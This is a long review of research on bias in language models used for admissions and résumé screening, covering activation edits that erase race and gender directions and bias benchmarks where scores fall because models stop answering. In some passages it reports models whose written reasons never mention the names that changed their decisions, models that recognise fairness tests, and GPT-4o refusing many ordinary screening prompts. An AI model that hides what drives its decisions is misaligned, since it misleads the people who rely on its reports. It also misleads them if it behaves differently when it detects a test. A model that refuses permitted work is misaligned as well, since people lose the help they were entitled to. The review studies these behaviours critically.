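Nguyen and Tan also tested fairness instructions. Telling Gemma that it was "very important" for race and other characteristics not to influence the decision cut its admissions score from 13.54 to 5.49. But it also cut the acceptance rate from 55.4 to 3.8 per cent, and the highest possible score at that rate is 6.5, so the few remaining acceptances depended on the name almost as much as they could. A plain request not to discriminate raised the score to 19.60, and a sentence rejecting affirmative action made Gemma reject everyone. Most of the instructions made Llama accept almost everyone,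 which also produces a score near zero.

Acceptance rates reveal these failures, but they cannot show that an edit worked by removing information about race. The control with random dimensions is meant to test that, but it is not a close match for race averaging because it zeroes its dimensions instead of averaging them. Averaging over 500 random dimensions would be a fairer comparison, but Nguyen and Tan do not list it among their baselines.

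Full averaging makes the 500 race dimensions identical for everybody, just as race averaging does, yet it barely reduced the bias score in admissions and more than tripled it in hiring. The name must still have affected the decision in another way, most likely because later layers retrieved it again from earlier in the prompt. Race averaging at a single token does not prevent this either, so it cannot have removed all of the model's information about race.

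Neither measure shows whether the edited model still prefers well-qualified applicants. If the 500 dimensions also encode applicants' grades, averaging them could make the model treat strong and weak applicants more alike while leaving the overall acceptance rate about the same.

### Weaker results in Llama

In Llama, interchange accuracy reached at most 74 per cent. Race averaging lowered the admissions score from 14.20 to 9.58, but it reversed the gap between Asian and White applicants without shrinking it. Asian applicants led by 56 to 50.5 per cent before averaging, and White applicants led by 56 to 50 per cent afterwards.

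In hiring, race averaging raised BiasScore from 26.79 to 37.84. The acceptance rate for Asian applicants fell from 83 to 19.75 per cent, while the rate for White applicants rose from 50 to 84.5 per cent. Averaging gave all applicants the same values in the race subspace, so the new gap must come from elsewhere in the model. The original preference for Asian applicants was apparently the net result of opposing effects, and averaging removed those on one side. Projection again made the model reject every applicant.

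### Moving the subspace to another prompt

Nguyen and Tan then applied the subspace they had trained on Gemma's admissions decisions to three new settings: hiring, admissions profiles formatted as bulleted lists, and admissions profiles that stated the applicant's race instead of giving a name. The table shows each BiasScore, with the change in acceptance rate in percentage points in brackets.

| New setting | No edit | Race averaging | Random projection | Full averaging |
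|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.25) | 3.95 (+5.69) | 20.67 (−38.06) |
| Profile as a list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.19) | 6.52 (+23.00) | 15.19 (−7.75) |
| Race stated outright | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.50) | 23.03 (−5.25) | 5.05 (+16.19) |

Nguyen and Tan count the first test as a success because the admissions subspace reduced bias in hiring by 63 per cent. But deleting random dimensions achieved almost three-quarters of that reduction. Race averaging outperformed random deletion by 1.28 points, about as much as the unedited model's hiring score differed between two sets of results (8.55 and 7.28). Random deletion also made Gemma reject every job applicant at layer 12 but raised the acceptance rate at layer 11, so a single random subspace does not reliably show how random subspaces usually affect the model.

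Neither edit worked with the list format. After race averaging, Gemma accepted only 3.75 per cent of applicants. An acceptance rate that low caps BiasScore at 6.5, so the fall from 9.50 to 3.11 is not evidence of fairness. Gemma also accepted Black applicants more than four times as often as Asian applicants (5.25 against 1.25 per cent). After race projection, it rejected everyone.

Nguyen and Tan changed more than the layout in the new format, which they describe as a seemingly innocuous change. The original prompt gave the university's acceptance rate as 1 per cent and asked the model to be very selective, while the list version gave a rate of 20 per cent and asked it to consider carefully. Either difference could move the activations, so the bullet points may not have caused the failure. In the reverse test, a subspace trained on lists reduced the score for ordinary text from 10.94 to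 6.44 and raised the acceptance rate by only two points. Full averaging did nearly as well, with a score of 7.31.

Gemma favoured White applicants when it could infer race only from names, but when the prompt stated race, it accepted only 18.75 per cent of White applicants, compared with 57 to 70.75 per cent of the other groups. Race averaging greatly reduced this bias, but full averaging reduced it by almost the same amount and changed the acceptance rate less. The result therefore gives no reason to think that the 500 dimensions in particular mattered.

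A model may process explicit racial labels and indirect cues to race through partly different computations. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that, in medical text, explicit labels and indirect cues such as a patient's language or country were associated with overlapping but distinct sets of neurons.

Llama's subspace did not transfer usefully. Moved from admissions to hiring, race averaging made the model accept every applicant, for another BiasScore of 0.

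### Is there one race representation to find?

Testing whether a subspace transfers to new inputs is useful because a flexible search can find one that works by accident. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied how Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, computes whether a price lies between two limits. The subspaces they found kept working when they changed the limits, added irrelevant text or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". The same search on an untrained model reached an interchange accuracy of up to 69 per cent, hardly better than always giving the most common answer, and this fell to zero under the same changes.

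Gemma's subspace also worked on new applicants, so its failure to transfer does not mean it was found by chance. The failure is still evidence against calling it *the* representation of race. The 500 dimensions might represent race only in one kind of prompt, or they might mostly encode how a name affects the answer to that prompt.

Research on simpler concepts suggests that methods that select for influence on the answer tend to find something specific to the prompt format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared two sets of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One set had the most influence on answers in tasks such as finding antonyms, and the other responded most consistently to the concept across formats. In each of the four models, the top 20 heads of each kind had at most four in common.

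The vectors built from the influential heads on open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those built on multiple-choice prompts. Adding the multiple-choice antonym vector while a model was processing "salty" mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, as if an answer option came next. The vector from the more consistent heads raised the probability of "sweet". Vectors from these heads generally had a weaker effect when the formats matched, but they transferred better between formats.

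Changing the prompt format may shift the directions for many concepts in a similar way. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts across prompt formats and found that ten dimensions accounted for 71 to 75 per cent of the shift. If race directions shift in the same way, researchers might be able to estimate the shift and correct for it without having to find the race direction again from scratch.

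Nguyen and Tan recommend training a new subspace for each kind of decision, which requires only sample profiles and substitute names. Karvonen and Marks later reported broader transfer with résumés, so the failure on lists need not hold for every method. But with a subspace trained like Nguyen and Tan's, both the bias and the acceptance rates need to be tested again even if the prompt is just rewritten.

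## Race and gender in realistic résumé screening

Karvonen and Marks report the strongest evidence so far that erasure can stop biased decisions. They edited four open models, with 12 to 27 billion parameters, while the models screened real résumés. Changing the name on a résumé shifted a model's average interview rate by up to 12 percentage points before the edit, and usually by less than 1 point after it. They had found the race and gender directions in a separate dataset, so the result shows that the edit carried over to new text. Nguyen and Tan's race subspace mostly did not carry over.

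### Small gaps in short prompts, larger gaps in detailed ones

Karvonen and Marks started with 120 information-technology résumés and dropped nine very long ones. They made four versions of each remaining résumé, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. This produced 222 matched pairs for race and 222 for gender under each prompt. The model acted as a screening agent and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the candidate should get an interview.

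Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was several paragraphs on fair hiring principles. Another explicitly ruled out both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups. In short prompts these instructions seemed to be enough, since the average race gap was at most 2 points in all four open models.

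The gaps grew when the prompt named an employer, such as Meta or General Motors, and included text about company culture from its careers page. With Meta's text, the race gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to nearly 12 points. Three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o) had race gaps of 6 to 9 points. The race gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones, and the mostly smaller gender gaps favoured women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text left the gaps in the commercial models about the same size.

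Karvonen and Marks also asked commercial models to reason briefly before answering. For this test they replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone when told to be highly selective. With Meta's text, the race gaps in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-4o were 0.2 to 3.8 points. They rose to between 4.6 and 7.7 points when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. In the discussion under a post about the study, *Race and gender bias as an example*, one of the authors said they had no strong guess why.

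A model may look fair under a short prompt partly because it accepts nearly everyone, which leaves few borderline decisions for a name to change. In the short prompts, the open models accepted 86 to 95 per cent of candidates. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 87 per cent when it reasoned first, with a race gap of 0.2 points. Under the top-10-per-cent rule, it accepted 47 per cent, with a gap of 7.2 points.

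### Reasons that never mention race

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks checked more than 1,000 responses with keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o, and found none that mentioned race or gender as a reason. They looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the name or pronouns.

In one of these, Claude recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams", whose experience was mostly in the military, because her core skills were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

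In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) later reused the résumés in an automated search for unstated biases. A language model proposed features that might affect the decisions, and the researchers varied each one and checked whether the screening model cited it. They found effects of about 3 to 5 points in favour of female or Black candidates in several models, including Gemma-3 12B and Claude Sonnet 4. Their standard for "unstated" was looser, since a bias still counted if the model cited the feature in up to 30 per cent of the decisions that flipped.

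### How the edit works

The directions came from a synthetic set of short decision scenarios that Anthropic had published in 2023. The models already treated the groups alike on these scenarios, so the directions record how activations differ between groups, without any biased decision to learn from. At each layer, Karvonen and Marks proceeded as follows:

1. Average the activations over all tokens for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Call the result δ.
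2. Divide each entry of δ by σ, the standard deviation of that entry, and scale the resulting vector to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every token's activation v to the midpoint for race and gender together:

v' = v − (v·u_race − b_race) u_race − (v·u_gender − b_gender) u_gender

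Dividing by σ gives less weight to entries that vary a lot. Karvonen and Marks found that it reduced the damage to general knowledge in the Gemma-3 models, which have unusually large activations and which plain zeroing had broken. Without this division, a few very large entries may dominate the difference in means, so that deleting it also removes much that is unrelated to race.

The scaling has a cost, because u no longer points along δ. After the edit for one attribute, the difference between the group means is

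δ' = δ − (δ·u)u

This is zero only if u and δ are parallel, which requires σ to be the same for every entry on which the groups differ. In the worked example, δ was (2, 0.5). If h1 has a standard deviation of 4 and h2 has one of 1, dividing δ by these gives (0.5, 0.5), so u points equally along both axes. The edit then subtracts (1.25, 1.25) from δ and leaves (0.75, −0.75). The groups still have different means, so a linear probe can still tell them apart, by the theorem behind LEACE.

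Editing both attributes at once adds another small discrepancy. If the race and gender directions are not at right angles, the gender correction also moves the activation along the race direction, away from the midpoint.

So the formula does not guarantee that race becomes unreadable, and Karvonen and Marks report no probe on the edited activations. It also does not guarantee fair decisions. In the example, changing only the name still moves the edited activation by (1, −1), which lowers the score by 1, whereas before the edit the same change raised the score by 2. The edit worked in four real models, but this is an experimental finding about how those models use race and gender. Karvonen and Marks explicitly aimed to neutralise the effect of the two attributes on decisions, not to remove every representation of them.

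### The gaps after the edit

The table shows how much more often each model accepted Black candidates than White ones, in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A negative number means the model accepted White candidates more often. In the college setting, the résumés had no names, and only a college affiliation suggested race.

| Model | Meta: before | After | College: before | After | General Motors, top 10%: before | After |
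|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | 5.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.5 |

The largest average gap left in any setting was with Mistral and Meta's text, where the edit reduced the bias in favour of women from 6.8 points to 2.4. Karvonen and Marks describe the remaining bias as typically under 1 point and always below 2.5.

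That limit holds for the averages but not for every prompt. The edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction, and it favoured men by 3.2 points with another. These gaps largely cancel in the average of the four prompts, which favours women by 0.7 points, but an employer would use only one prompt. Some of this variation may be chance, because a gap of 5.4 points is a net difference of only 12 decisions in 222 pairs.

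The edit did little harm to general knowledge in most of the models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Mistral lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7.

The edit sometimes had a larger effect on who got an interview. In the short prompts, it changed overall acceptance rates by at most 1.8 percentage points. With Meta's text, Gemma-3 12B accepted 67.0 per cent of candidates after the edit, up from 53.5 per cent. Correcting bias cannot fully explain this increase, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. Acceptance rose for both racial groups, from 48 per cent of White candidates and 59 per cent of Black candidates to about 67 per cent of each.

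In Mistral, by contrast, the rate for White candidates barely changed (34 to 33 per cent), while the rate for Black candidates fell from 46 to 33 per cent. The same edit closed the gap in both models, but it made Mistral stricter and the other model more lenient. Under the top-10-per-cent rule for General Motors, Gemma-3 12B accepted 59 per cent of candidates before the edit and 74 per cent after it, even further from what the prompt specified.

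The race gap had nearly vanished at acceptance rates of 33 and 67 per cent, where a large gap could still have appeared. This differs from the false successes in simulated admissions, where models scored well by rejecting everyone.

### Inferring race from a college

Details in a job application can suggest a candidate's race even when the name is removed, which is a common safeguard. To test this, Karvonen and Marks removed the personal details and added one line saying that the candidate was active in a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to suggest Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory, whose students are mostly White, to suggest White ones. Howard and Georgetown are in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are in Atlanta, so the two groups roughly matched in location.

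All four models favoured the historically Black colleges, by 2.3 to 7.6 points. The edit reduced these gaps to between 0.3 and 2.1 points, even though its directions came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. In Gemma-3 12B, it slightly reversed the preference, and the model favoured Georgetown and Emory under all four instructions.

Besides race, a college can indicate such things as prestige, wealth and academic specialisation, and Morehouse is also a men's college. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they cannot isolate race as the cause, but they regard the edit's success as their best evidence that it is. If the models had been responding to prestige, deleting a race direction should not have helped.

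This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the deleted direction encodes only race. The names used to find such a direction may also suggest social class, and the edit removed the gender direction at the same time. Deleting an unrelated direction at every layer would have shown how much of the reduction depends on removing race and gender in particular, but they report no such control, either here or in the test with names.

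Membership of an alumni network is weak evidence of technical skill, so few people would object to removing its effect. But an edit that changes how a model responds to indirect signals of race or gender could also weaken the effect of relevant experience that is more common in one group. Karvonen and Marks had no independent ratings of the candidates, so they could not test whether the edited models still picked the best ones.

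*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) studies a wider range of indirect signals in anonymised résumés. Models guess gender and ethnicity from hobbies, volunteering, activities and languages, and the study removes one category at a time to see which ones the guesses depend on. Nobody appears to have tried the edit on signals like these.

### Where the tests stop

All the tests used matched pairs, so they cannot show whether the edit would narrow or widen the group gap in a real pool of applicants.

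As in the emergency-department cases, a small signed gap can hide many inconsistent decisions. Karvonen and Marks do not report how many decisions still depended on the name after the edit.

A stricter test would compare the edited model's answers with the same model's answers to résumés without names. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for instructions to ignore race and gender. The instructions partly reduced the gaps between groups, but they also made the models' answers less like those given without any information about race or gender. An edit could have the same effect, and the rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate is a reason to check.

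The edited models still received the instructions against bias, so the results show only what the edit adds to those instructions. The tests compared only Black with White candidates and men with women. The edit relies on a midpoint between two group averages, which has no single equivalent for four or five groups, so handling that many would need a subspace.

The prompts were more realistic than earlier ones but still contained very little information about the job. A reader of the authors' post objected that real advertisements mostly list duties and requirements. One of the authors agreed that this was a fair point and explained that the résumés covered such varied skills that most candidates would not have suited any one detailed description. The author also confirmed that the team had not tried fine-tuning as a comparison, so it is unknown whether ordinary training could do as well.

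Finally, the edit requires access to a model's activations. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o but could not edit them, and an employer who uses a model through an API usually can't either.

### Why this worked better than in simulated admissions

The most obvious difference from Nguyen and Tan's experiments is that Karvonen and Marks changed every token at every layer, which left later layers much less opportunity to retrieve the name. Nguyen and Tan changed a single token at one layer, so later layers could retrieve it again.

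Their edit was also much narrower. It changed two directions per layer, while Nguyen and Tan had overwritten 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so it was less likely to destroy information about grades or experience. Its directions came from comparing groups rather than from searching for whatever changed the answer to one prompt, so they may depend less on the prompt's format.

But the models and the task differed too. Nguyen and Tan used much smaller models, and larger models may represent race more consistently across texts. They described applicants with short lists of invented credentials, and Gemma favoured White applicants, while the résumé screeners favoured Black ones. Their bias score also counted changes in either direction, whereas the résumé gaps are signed. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the edit succeed.

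### Hiring bias in newer models

Audits from 2026 suggest that the bias depends heavily on the model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates. The pairs were matched to real job postings, and the candidates in each pair differed only in having a Black or White name. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment had found among human employers. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four had no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. The evidence for a trend away from favouring White names depends on a single older model, GPT-3.5.

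Training after pretraining seems to produce much of the newer pattern. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models before and after this training, using profiles that stated each candidate's group. The advantages for women and for Black candidates became about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled. An edit aimed at race and gender would probably not correct the disability penalty.

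*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found almost no demographic bias in five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56 per cent of candidates, and the race gap was 0.2 points, within the margin of error. Borderline cases are therefore not enough to produce a gap.

When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference, or more. The models also recognised obvious tests. When asked what a set of identical profiles under different names was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time.

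These results are consistent with Karvonen and Marks, whose models also looked nearly fair in short prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts and only 12 basic hiring profiles, without text about company culture. It is still unclear whether such details would bring out larger gaps in the newer models.

### The wording of the advertisement and the cue for race

Which group the bias favours can also change with the wording of the job advertisement. For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) wrote 20 pairs of advertisements with the same job titles. One advertisement in each pair promised equal opportunity, and the other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. The prompts stated each candidate's race, and six small open models rated how well each job suited the candidate. The inclusive wording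 raised non-White candidates' scores, and the cultural-fit wording lowered them.

Moving both groups to the same midpoint doesn't require knowing which group the advertisement favours, which is an advantage here. Adding a fixed correction to one group's activations would reduce the bias with one advertisement and worsen it with the other. However, Karvonen and Marks did not test the midpoint edit on a gap that favoured White or male candidates.

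A direction learned from one cue may also miss bias triggered by another. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled the user's race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how each cue changed a model's advice on health, salaries or the law. Across questions, the changes caused by names and by explicit labels for the same group correlated at about 0.84, but those caused by African American dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49. Changing the cue sometimes reversed the estimated gap between Black and White users. If hiring decisions behave similarly, erasing a direction learned from names might not correct a model's reaction to the dialect in a cover letter.

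When the name is the only cue, removing it from the text can be simpler than editing activations. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap. However, GPT-4o refused to answer 42 per cent of the prompts in which a placeholder replaced the name.

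### No direct replication yet

There appears to be no independent replication of the edit on résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the behavioural finding without editing activations.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) adapted the hiring task for three smaller models from the Gemma-2 and Llama-3 families. They computed a direction for expertise from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their opposites. Steering against this direction lowered Llama-3-8B's hiring rate from 95 to 41 per cent, so the direction could influence decisions. They report that candidates' positions along the direction differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

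They did not try to erase anything, and there was no gap in hiring rates for an erasure to close. A replication would need prompts that produce a gap, and Karvonen and Marks had to add company details to get one.

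## Bias benchmark scores that fall because the model stops answering

Many bias tests let a model decline to answer, whereas a résumé screener must say yes or no. An edit can therefore lower the bias score by making the model decline more often, much as Gemma got a perfect score in simulated admissions by rejecting every applicant. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for this effect in BBQ, a standard benchmark for stereotyping.

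### How BBQ scores a model

For *BBQ* (2021), Parrish, Chen and colleagues wrote short scenes, each based on a documented stereotype, about two people from different groups. In one scene, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher. The model answers a question such as "Who is bad at math?" by choosing the girl, the boy or an option such as "cannot be determined".

An *ambiguous* question gives only this scene, so "unknown" is the correct answer. A *disambiguated* question adds the missing information, for example that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was scared of failing. The correct answer is then one of the two people, and it fits the stereotype in half of the questions. Each scene also comes with the reverse question ("Who is good at math?"), so a model that tends to answer "the girl" to either question does not look biased. The set has 58,492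 questions about age, religion, disability and other categories.

Let q be the share of answers that fit the stereotype, counting only answers that name a person. The score for disambiguated questions is

s_dis = 2q − 1

This is 1 if every such answer fits the stereotype, 0 if half of them do and −1 if none do. For ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues multiplied the same quantity by the error rate, because a biased answer does more harm if it happens more often. Naming a person is the only possible error on these questions, so the error rate is also the answer rate a:

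s_amb = a(2q − 1)

Suppose a model names a person in 80 per cent of ambiguous questions, and three-quarters of those answers fit the stereotype. It scores 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4. If it names a person in only 20 per cent of questions, and the same share of those answers fit the stereotype, it scores 0.1, and if it never names anyone, it scores 0.

That is a real improvement on ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is the correct answer. But an edit may also make the model decline questions that do have an answer. The disambiguated score leaves out "unknown" answers, so it would not show this. Researchers therefore also have to report accuracy or the answer rate.

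Ordinary training can lower scores in the same way. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared 30 language models and found that instruction tuning mainly makes models abstain from answering.

### An edit eight times as strong as erasure

Li and colleagues took the average difference between activations for stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They then edited the activations at one layer along this direction u:

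h' = h − α(h·u)u

Plain projection uses α = 1, which removes the component along u. The main results use α = 8, which reverses that component and makes it seven times as large. An activation at 3 along the direction moves to −21 instead of 0, so these results don't show what erasing the direction would do.

The edit lowered the ambiguous score in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average. It lowered the disambiguated score in only eight, by 0.020 on average. Some of those eight decreases moved the score further from neutral, which is zero, as when it fell from −0.023 to −0.051. By the published figures, the disambiguated score moved closer to zero in only four categories.

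The table shows four of the 11 categories. The preference column gives 2q − 1 for ambiguous questions, which is the ambiguous score divided by the answer rate.

| Category | Ambiguous score | Answer rate | Preference | Disambiguated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.075 → 0.072 | 84.5% → 48.5% | 0.089 → 0.148 | 0.017 → 0.075 |
| Age | 0.344 → 0.101 | 97.9% → 65.2% | 0.351 → 0.155 | 0.007 → 0.027 |
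| Socioeconomic status | 0.373 → 0.020 | 89.2% → 54.2% | 0.418 → 0.037 | 0.065 → 0.019 |
| Physical appearance | 0.420 → 0.071 | 91.5% → 81.5% | 0.459 → 0.087 | 0.066 → −0.005 |

For religion, among answers that named a person, the share that fitted the stereotype rose from about 54 per cent before the edit (a preference of 0.075 / 0.845 = 0.089) to about 57 per cent after it (0.072 / 0.485 = 0.148). The published ambiguous score still improved slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072, because the model named a person less often. If only the answer rate had changed, the score would have fallen to 0.485 × 0.089 = 0.043, but the stronger preference cancelled most of that fall.

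Religion is the clearest case, but it isn't typical. In nine of the 11 categories, the lower answer rate alone explains less than half of the fall in the ambiguous score. For physical appearance, it explains only about an eighth. Most of the fall came from a more even split between the two groups in the remaining answers.

That more even split may not mean less bias either. A model that picks a person at random also has q = ½ and scores 0, and Qwen was badly damaged. In a separate check at the same strength, its accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 54.5 to 31.8 per cent, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 11.6 to 57.4.

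### Declining questions that have an answer

Li and colleagues then tested 250 disambiguated questions from each of six categories. The edit changed the answer to "unknown" in 312 of the 1,500 (20.8 per cent), although all of them could be answered. The rate for ambiguous questions was only slightly higher, at 23.1 per cent.

However, 290 of the 312 changes were in religion and gender identity. For religion, 83.2 per cent of the answerable questions flipped, and the edited model got only 8.4 per cent right. In the other four categories combined, 2.2 per cent flipped. For physical appearance and disability, the edit produced new "unknown" answers mainly on ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct (13.6 and 10 per cent, compared with 4.4 and 1.2 per cent of answerable questions).

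One of the flipped questions asks which friend is a religious extremist. The original model chose "The Muslim friend", with a typical probability of about 43 per cent per token. The edited model chose "Not known", with about 0.1 per cent. The edit had made "Not known" much more likely than before, but it won only because the probabilities of the other two answers had fallen below it. All three answers were so improbable that the edited model's choice is hardly evidence of deliberate abstention.

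The size of the effect also depends on how Li and colleagues determined the model's answer. They chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token instead of letting the model write an answer. On a sample of 600 questions, "unknown" answers rose by 20.2 points with this method, but by only 2.1 points when the log-probabilities were summed instead of averaged. In a wider check, though, the effect persisted with summing in five of six categories.

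Two further tests support the concern that bias scores can fall because the model stops answering. On ambiguous questions about age, instructing the unedited model to abstain raised the share of "unknown" answers from 2.1 to 23.4 per cent and cut stereotyped answers from 52.1 to 32.4 per cent. On StereoSet, a benchmark whose third option is an irrelevant sentence instead of "unknown", the edit changed the rate of relevant answers by at most 1.6 points in four models.

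Li and colleagues call the Qwen setting a stress test. Across 99 configurations, the change in how often the model answered explained a median of 4 per cent of the change in stereotyped answers. It explained more than half of that change in 17 per cent of the configurations and more than all of it in 11 per cent.

### Llama changed its preference but overshot

The same recipe had nearly the opposite effect on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The disambiguated score fell in all six categories tested, and the answer rate barely changed in five of them. Li and colleagues interpret this as a genuine change in preference.

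The lower scores did not mean less bias, because all six ended below zero and five were further from zero than before. The largest change was from 0.083 to −0.381, which means that only 31 per cent of the answers that named a person fit the stereotype. About half of the correct answers fit it, so at least 19 per cent of the model's answers that named a person must have wrongly gone against the stereotype.

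Li and colleagues also report that Llama's ambiguous score did not change in any category. With a steady answer rate, this means the preference on ambiguous questions did not change either. That is odd, because a preference has the most room to affect the answer when the question is ambiguous.

### The direction that separates answers and the direction that changes them

To see why the edit in Qwen affected preference so inconsistently, Li and colleagues looked for the direction that affects it most. For each option, they computed the gradient of its score, the direction that raises it fastest. Their method, *Gradient-Constrained Direction Design* or GCD, combines the gradients as follows:

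1. Average the gradients over half of the question templates, giving g_A for the anti-stereotyped option, g_S for the stereotyped one and g_U for "unknown".
2. Subtract to get g = g_A − g_S, the direction that shifts preference fastest.
3. Project g_U out of g, so that a small step along the result leaves the score for "unknown" unchanged.
4. Scale the result to length 1 and use it in place of u in the same edit.

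For a small step along a direction, the change in preference is proportional to the cosine of the angle between that direction and g. The cosine between the original bias direction and the GCD direction averaged −0.016, where 0 means the two are at right angles. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about this size. So small steps along the original bias direction, which best separated stereotyped from other answers, had almost no effect on which answer the model preferred.

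*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) tested a similar cosine rule on truthfulness and sentiment. Predicted and measured steering effects correlated at 0.91 or higher in all six cases. The paper's reference direction was the difference in means, so a difference in means can steer some behaviours effectively. The rule also applies only to small changes, and an edit with α = 8 is not small, so the bias direction could have a near-zero cosine and still change Qwen's preference substantially in some categories.

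Li and colleagues conclude that their bias direction mostly represents confidence, and they credit Stephanie Buttigieg and colleagues with finding this in similar directions. But their geometric evidence is inconsistent. They estimated an axis for non-committal answers and describe it as nearly identical to the bias direction, with a cosine of at least 0.997. Their appendix instead gives this figure as the cosine between the bias direction before and after removing that axis. If removing the axis hardly changed the bias direction, the two must have been nearly perpendicular. The edit did make the model decline to answer more often, but the reason is still unclear.

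### A gentler edit, but not because of its constraint

On question templates that Li and colleagues had not used to find the directions, GCD did far less damage:

| Qwen2.5-7B, α = 8 | Original bias direction | GCD |
|---|---|---|
| Change in "unknown" answers | +7.05 points | −0.49 points |
| Accuracy on disambiguated questions (48.3% unedited) | 45.8% | 49.3% |
| Average change in preference | −0.0040 | −0.0160 |
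| Perplexity (11.6 unedited) | 101.3 | 12.8 |

Li and colleagues describe the third row as a fourfold larger change in preference, but the original direction's average is small because large effects in opposite directions cancel out, from −0.160 for disability to +0.283 for socioeconomic status. The original direction moved preference by 0.098 in a typical category, ignoring the sign, compared with 0.029 for GCD. GCD's advantage is that it avoids these erratic swings. About two-thirds of its average comes from gender identity.

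Deriving the direction from gradients helped, but the constraint in step 3, which was meant to keep the model answering, made little difference. Li and colleagues tested the constraint on the age questions by projecting out g_U, g_S, g_A or nothing. All four versions changed the rate of "unknown" answers by −0.9 points at layer 18, and their effects on preference were also close (−0.025 without a constraint and −0.031 with any of the three).

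GCD did not help with Llama, where abstention had not been much of a problem. It increased stereotyped preference by 0.012, whereas the original direction reduced it by 0.050.

### Earlier signs in Claude

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had already shown that a direction's label predicts its effects poorly. The company added multiples of 29 sparse autoencoder features to Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, at strengths from −20 to 20, and measured the effects on BBQ, political questions and two tests of knowledge. The knowledge scores changed little for any feature at strengths between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply outside that range.

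One feature responded to discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration by 21.6 per cent, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9 per cent. Anthropic points out that it had labelled features by the text that activates them, which need not match their effect on the output.

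In an example from the appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, it offered versions with both "he" and "she". With the gender-bias feature set to 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession.

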